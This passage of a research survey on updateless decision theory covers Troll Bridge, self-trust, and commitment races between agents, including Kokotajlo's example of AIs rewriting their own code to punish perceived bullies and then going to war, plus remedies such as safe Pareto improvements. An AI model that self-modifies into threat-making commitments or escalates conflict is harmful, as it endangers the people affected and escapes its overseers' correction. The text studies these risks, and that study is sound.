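A slow-growing f only delays this. In counterfactual mugging, the digits can become harder as n grows, so a slow enough f never catches up with them. In Troll Bridge, one proof covers every sufficiently large n, and any f that keeps growing eventually gives the market time to find it. An f that stopped growing might avoid the proof, but then the early market would stop improving too.

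Refusing to cross is not obviously a mistake. Demski's later post *Troll Bridge* mostly discusses versions where the troll punishes logical inconsistency. A commenter there argued that the reasoning is sane, because you shouldn't cross if crossing would show that your reasoning is unsound and the troll punishes unsound reasoning. Demski compared this to rejecting a chess move because only a mad player would make it, without first working out what the move does.

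His stronger complaint is that the agent doesn't weigh the risk at all. In a probabilistic version, crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. The agent refuses to cross even when the explosion would leave it only a millionth of a point worse off than staying, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

Paul Christiano doubted the original argument and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that in a market where prices jump to 100% as soon as a sentence is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin that trader at once, which supports step 3. In an ordinary inductor, prices move towards 100% quickly but not immediately, and he accepted that this difference might block the proof. Limited computing power doesn't obviously block it, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's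 Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) follows up Christiano's doubt and concludes that markets whose prices jump as soon as a sentence is proved probably do end up refusing to cross, and that ordinary inductors apparently can too. Once a proof of X appears, betting on X carries no risk, so even a poor trader can buy as many shares as it can name and overwhelm a rich one.

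The proposed remedy limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. A rich trader can then keep the market's expected value for crossing high even if a proof of X appears. Step 3 therefore fails, and the proof never appears. With payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for the explosion, this trader starts buying when the expected value of crossing falls below 0.51, and is ready to spend its whole starting budget by the time it reaches 0.505. Its opponents lose money on average because crossing nearly always succeeds. The argument assumes that news of successes and failures reaches the market without bias, and it relies on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls. The modified market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, though it reportedly keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

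Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) objects that this kind of solution is unprincipled, because it is normally better for beliefs to follow proofs more closely, but here that would make the agent's decisions worse. He prefers to distinguish the agent's counterfactual estimate, of what would happen if it crossed, from its expectation conditional on crossing. If a proof of X did appear, the conditional expectation would fall, but the counterfactual estimate could stay high. The agent would then cross safely, so step 3 fails again. With no proof to lower the conditional expectation, the two estimates agree in practice. Demski had not constructed such a theory, and adopting one would mean giving up the idea that policy selection needs only ordinary conditional expectations.

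*Musings on Exploration* disputes how much Troll Bridge shows, arguing that some version of it plausibly defeats almost any agent. If a troll punished every agent that crossed without a record of successful crossings, no agent could build up a record. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, because the agent has no way to succeed. In the original problem, the agent could succeed by crossing, but its own proof stops it.

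### Would the agent keep its own policy?

Demski's test problems each involve a single action. To examine whether the agent would have reason to change itself, he considered a longer problem in which it picks one policy at the start and uses it throughout. He thought such a policy would probably have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same.

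This didn't fully satisfy Demski, because the policy is locked in. A clever policy might search for better policies to imitate, but someone would have to check that it does so sensibly. He would have preferred an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that UDT agents would not prefer to modify themselves. All the proofs assume some form of fairness, meaning that the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Without this assumption, agents could be punished simply for not modifying themselves.

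Fairness is enough to ensure that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any policy that involves self-modification leads to some pattern of outward behaviour, and a policy that produces the same behaviour directly is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

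UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it does face this question of trust. One theorem assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good considered separately. The two-button problem violates this assumption because pressing green can look worse than pressing red. Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, since it rules out such traps.

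A further theorem requires the agent to know that it follows UDT 1.0, but not to know which actions it will take. The theorem makes up for this weaker requirement by assuming that each self-modification can change the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The agent must also coordinate its actions and have a very good idea of how valuable its best action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

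Fairness is a substantial assumption. A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* pointed out that an agent's decision to bind its later self may be evidence about different things than the later self's own decision would be. A person programming an AI probably decides much as other people would, whereas a superintelligence facing the same choice a thousand years later probably decides more like other superintelligences, so the person might have a reason to bind it. The reply was that the fairness assumption is meant to exclude such differences in how a decision comes about.

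None of these theorems applies to an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent's policy would naturally take the market's full list of prices as input, but a sentence stating that list is far longer than any sentence the market is trading. Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences so that each change in prices becomes a Bayesian update, which would give the inductor the kind of prior it normally lacks.

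Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further consistency conditions, this would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to limited computation and prove more realistic theorems. Earlier work by Demski and Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to such a theorem.

Demski's priorities have since changed. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he still planned to develop reflectively consistent theories inspired by UDT, but he had lost interest in approaches to self-trust based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic ones looked strong enough and less suspicious. *Abram Demski*, a more recent profile from MATS, a programme that pairs researchers with AI safety mentors, says he gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies trust between agents that update in the ordinary way, hoping to get closer to what happens in leading AI companies.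 In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents progress in AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

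## When several agents try to choose first: commitment races

In most of Demski's test problems, a predictor works out the agent's policy and reacts to it. Another agent, however, might have its own policy and want the first agent to react to it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (June 2019), Demski argued that UDT fails in such cases and that policy selection doesn't seem to fix the problem.

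In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who knows the other will go straight does better to swerve. An updateless agent can exploit this by settling on going straight and letting the other driver find out. Demski calls such an agent a bully, though an updateless agent can equally settle on never giving way to bullies.

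Two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other, because each chooses without seeing the other's choice. If an agent gives probability p to the other swerving, going straight is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10, while swerving is worth p − 1. Going straight is better whenever p is above 0.9. If both agents put p at 95%, each expects 0.45 from committing to go straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both commit and each loses 10.

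Neither agent has miscalculated, but their priors were badly wrong, and experience could have corrected them. An agent that had seen such opponents go straight one time in five would expect −1.2 from going straight and −0.2 from swerving, so it would swerve. But if an agent's choice depends on what it learns about its opponents, a bully can exploit it.

### Finding a shared equilibrium

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. This game of Chicken has three. In two, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and in the third, each driver swerves with 90% probability. The drivers still need some way to end up in the same equilibrium. In the comments on his essay, Demski complained that the usual theory assumes players know which equilibrium they are in, which is hard to believe when there are several.

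Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, and adjust to what happens. An updateless agent instead goes by what it believed before this experience. Agents that follow other decision theories can use the experience, though they also have to choose simultaneously. Demski compares updateless agents to people writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a bad way to coordinate.

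Imagined repetition also has a drawback. It puts the agents in something like a real repeated game, where each can reward or punish earlier moves. That makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but by the folk theorem, repeated games have many equilibria, and rational players do very badly in some of them.

Even if updateless agents can cooperate through logic alone, their cooperation may involve a simple form of learning. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when it can prove that the other player will, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots cooperate. Demski points out that the standard way to calculate what such programs do goes in rounds, and treats a statement as provable in one round if it held in every earlier round. On this reading, FairBot cooperates until the other player defects, and never cooperates again after that. This strategy is known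 as Grim Trigger in repeated games, though Demski offers the comparison as an intuition, not a proof.

Extra computing power may not help either. One commenter under the essay proposed an agent that searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that the other player will swerve. Another commenter asked what a human should do against a version powerful enough to simulate the human's decision. The human should go straight, because the agent will foresee this and swerve. The more powerful player loses, much as it does in Agent Simulates Predictor.

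A third view in the comments was that no strategy is best overall in games with several players, because how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing. Demski didn't dispute this. But decision theory can at least identify the best policy for a single agent given its uncertainty, and he wanted an equally satisfying account of games, without special rules for reasoning about other agents.

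### A harder decision in less time

An updateless agent wants to settle its policy before other agents do, so that they have to react to it. It also wants to know how they would react. Demski writes that when two such agents meet, the result is "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

In Chicken, the number of possible policies grows quickly. A driver has two actions. There are four policies for responding to the other driver's action, 16 for responding to the other's choice among those four, and 65,536 for responding to a choice among those 16. Wanting to choose first also leaves the agent less time to think and pushes it towards simple policies that others can easily predict.

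With policy selection, the agents would compete over f. Suppose two of them play Chicken in problem one million. The first chooses its policy after 19 steps and the second after 1,000. If 1,000 steps are enough to work out that the first agent will go straight, the second swerves. The second agent would have done better to choose sooner, but it would then have relied on even cruder prices.

Demski connects this with the veil of ignorance, the idea in moral philosophy that people should agree on rules as if they didn't know their own place in society. UDT uses this kind of veil to let an agent coordinate with itself. In counterfactual mugging, the version that sees heads and the version that sees tails share a prior, so they agree on a policy. Two separate agents may have no prior in common. People's beliefs tend to match because they have learned a lot from long experience of the same world.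 If two people set aside what they have learned, they may end up behind different veils, and neither can tell what the other's veil is like.

A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), an essay on trade between parties who can't communicate, makes a similar distinction. Updateless policy selection makes the best use of coordination that already exists, such as between one agent's possible selves, but doesn't create it between agents that had never considered each other. The commenter suggests that agents could sign a contract, which would be a computation that each allows to influence its policy. However, an agent that lets a new computation influence its policy is updating on logic, which probably gives up some of what updatelessness was supposed to protect. Another commenter doubts that such agents could identify each other, since there are far too many possible partners to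 model.

Demski tentatively suggested that agents might learn to be updateless. Each would use its experience to construct a veil that reflects the real possibilities, and veils made this way seem more likely to match. He didn't know whether this would be enough for the agents to coordinate.

### Kokotajlo's general statement

Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo described the difficulty more generally in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters more. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, before it learns what the others have committed to. The resulting commitment race can end in disaster if the agents commit before they have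 thought enough.

Which agent is first in such a race depends on what each knows about the others' commitments, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and at any moment it gives way to the commitments it already knows about. For example, if one agent commits on Monday after predicting and adapting to the commitment another will make on Tuesday, the Tuesday agent counts as first.

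In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, because the agent fixes how it will respond to whatever it learns later. He credits Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with describing this case before him. He adds that it is one example of a race that any agents of this kind can fall into, even if none of them has heard of UDT.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a related problem in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The bomb's owner forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, the owner carries it out, and both die.

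Such a disaster can happen even if no one is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

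For example, suppose the AIs are dividing $10, and one of them has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that AI $3.33 and the other $6.67, which is two thirds of the most each could have got. If each AI adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67. Each considers the other a bully, and when they meet, many years after committing, they go to war.

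One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI may only have to change its code. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work.

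### Yudkowsky and Soto on learning

Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that commitment races are a reason to doubt that superintelligent AIs would cooperate easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, replied that an agent afraid to learn didn't sound updateless to him. An updateless agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it unless someone is willing to lose out to punish it for learning. In Chicken, for example, it can learn that the other driver has committed to going straight and still go straight itself.

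Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured updateless agents when he called them scared of information. He thought the difficulty was deciding whether to let an action depend on the information. A driver who swerves on learning that the other has committed to going straight avoids crashes but encourages others to commit, while a driver who goes straight regardless deters some opponents and crashes into others. The better policy depends on what the opponents are like, which an updateless agent has to judge from its prior. Agents with different priors can therefore choose policies that clash, even if each chose correctly by its own beliefs.

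Yudkowsky's point seems right for an agent that has already found its best policy. But while an agent is still looking for one, what it works out about its opponents can change which policy looks best.

Yudkowsky had given a more specific answer in reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose two agents are splitting $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 each is fair. The second should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so it does worse than if it had asked for $5, no matter how early it committed. Conflict isn't guaranteed either, although the second agent expects only about $3.33.

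The rule depends on a standard of fairness, and Soto objected that the first agent could just as well punish the second for having the wrong standard. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outsmart the other. Soto accepted that this was possible but asked why most such agents would share that idea of fairness. Dai didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky said he couldn't resolve the underlying problem either and was only describing properties a solution should have.

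Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would be enough. Being smarter makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Bargaining seems closer to the second case, since smarter agents would find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni takes a middle position, expecting smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict but finding the usual arguments for this overconfident.

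The defender of being updateless about observations but not about computations argued that this would also stop commitment races from escalating, since agents could safely think first. Soto replied that he would gladly follow this rule if he were sure that everyone else would. But an agent that follows it may meet one that committed before thinking, and would then give way.

### Proposed remedies

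The simplest remedy is a delay. Suppose agents register their commitments on a shared system, and each commitment becomes binding only after a minute. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without seeing her commitment. They have time to notice the clash, and the rules allow Bob, who came second, to withdraw if Alice stands firm. This works only if everyone uses the system and nobody can easily commit outside it. It also relies on clock time, so it wouldn't help agents that predict each other without communicating.

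Agents could also make their commitments conditional. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead have committed its successor to demand 60% unless the other AI had made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that will back down gives the other a reason to demand more, so both may still prefer an unconditional demand.

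*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no great hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment. It also proposes a way to make clashes less damaging. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, a modest loss. But by the same arithmetic, two agents that each demanded 60% would both end up with 20%.

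Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to opponents that had bound themselves without knowing about the exception. This seems to do the agent no harm, because the exception can't have influenced those opponents. But if agents reason this way, committing blindly becomes advantageous again. The author also became less sure that an agent could avoid accidentally imagining the other agent accurately. This leaves the more limited claim that graded punishment can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

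*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) is about agents that commit before some important possibility has occurred to them. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had from the start and switches to the policy that is best under that prior.

In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor that moves first. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will go straight regardless, so at first that looks like her best policy. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her that it may be a crazy one that always does so. Let c be the probability she should have given this before the predictor moved. Going straight regardless is then worth −10c. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth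 −1, because even a normal predictor will go straight if it foresees that she will swerve. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10.

A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight only to make Alice think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues accept this vulnerability, because Alice would have chosen the same policy if she had thought of crazy predictors at the beginning. Kokotajlo objected that the race then continues in another form, with agents making wild commitments to influence each other's reconstructed priors. Macé and colleagues also largely leave aside logical uncertainty, which is central to policy selection. Demski took up the idea of open-mindedness in August 2024, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

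The Center on Long-Term Risk puts most of its hope in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They reduce the damage that a conflict would do, but bargain as if the damage were unchanged. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if their negotiations fail, they will fight without doomsday devices.

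The Chicken payoffs from earlier show why the agents have to bargain as before. Suppose the drivers fit bumpers that cut each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 5. If they drive exactly as they would have without bumpers, nobody is worse off, and two drivers who both committed to going straight lose less. But if they take the bumpers into account, going straight becomes the better choice once p is above 0.8 instead of 0.9. Two drivers who each put p at 0.85 would then go straight and crash, though they would have swerved without bumpers.

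An agent that expects its opponent to accept such an arrangement might therefore raise its demands beforehand, and the opponent might refuse to take part because of this. Even willing agents have to agree on the same improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use these arrangements by default, but that an AI or its developers could rule them out by mistake. One kind of improvement gives an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that others can threaten in place of what it really values. This arguably works only if the AI adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so it may still have to commit early.
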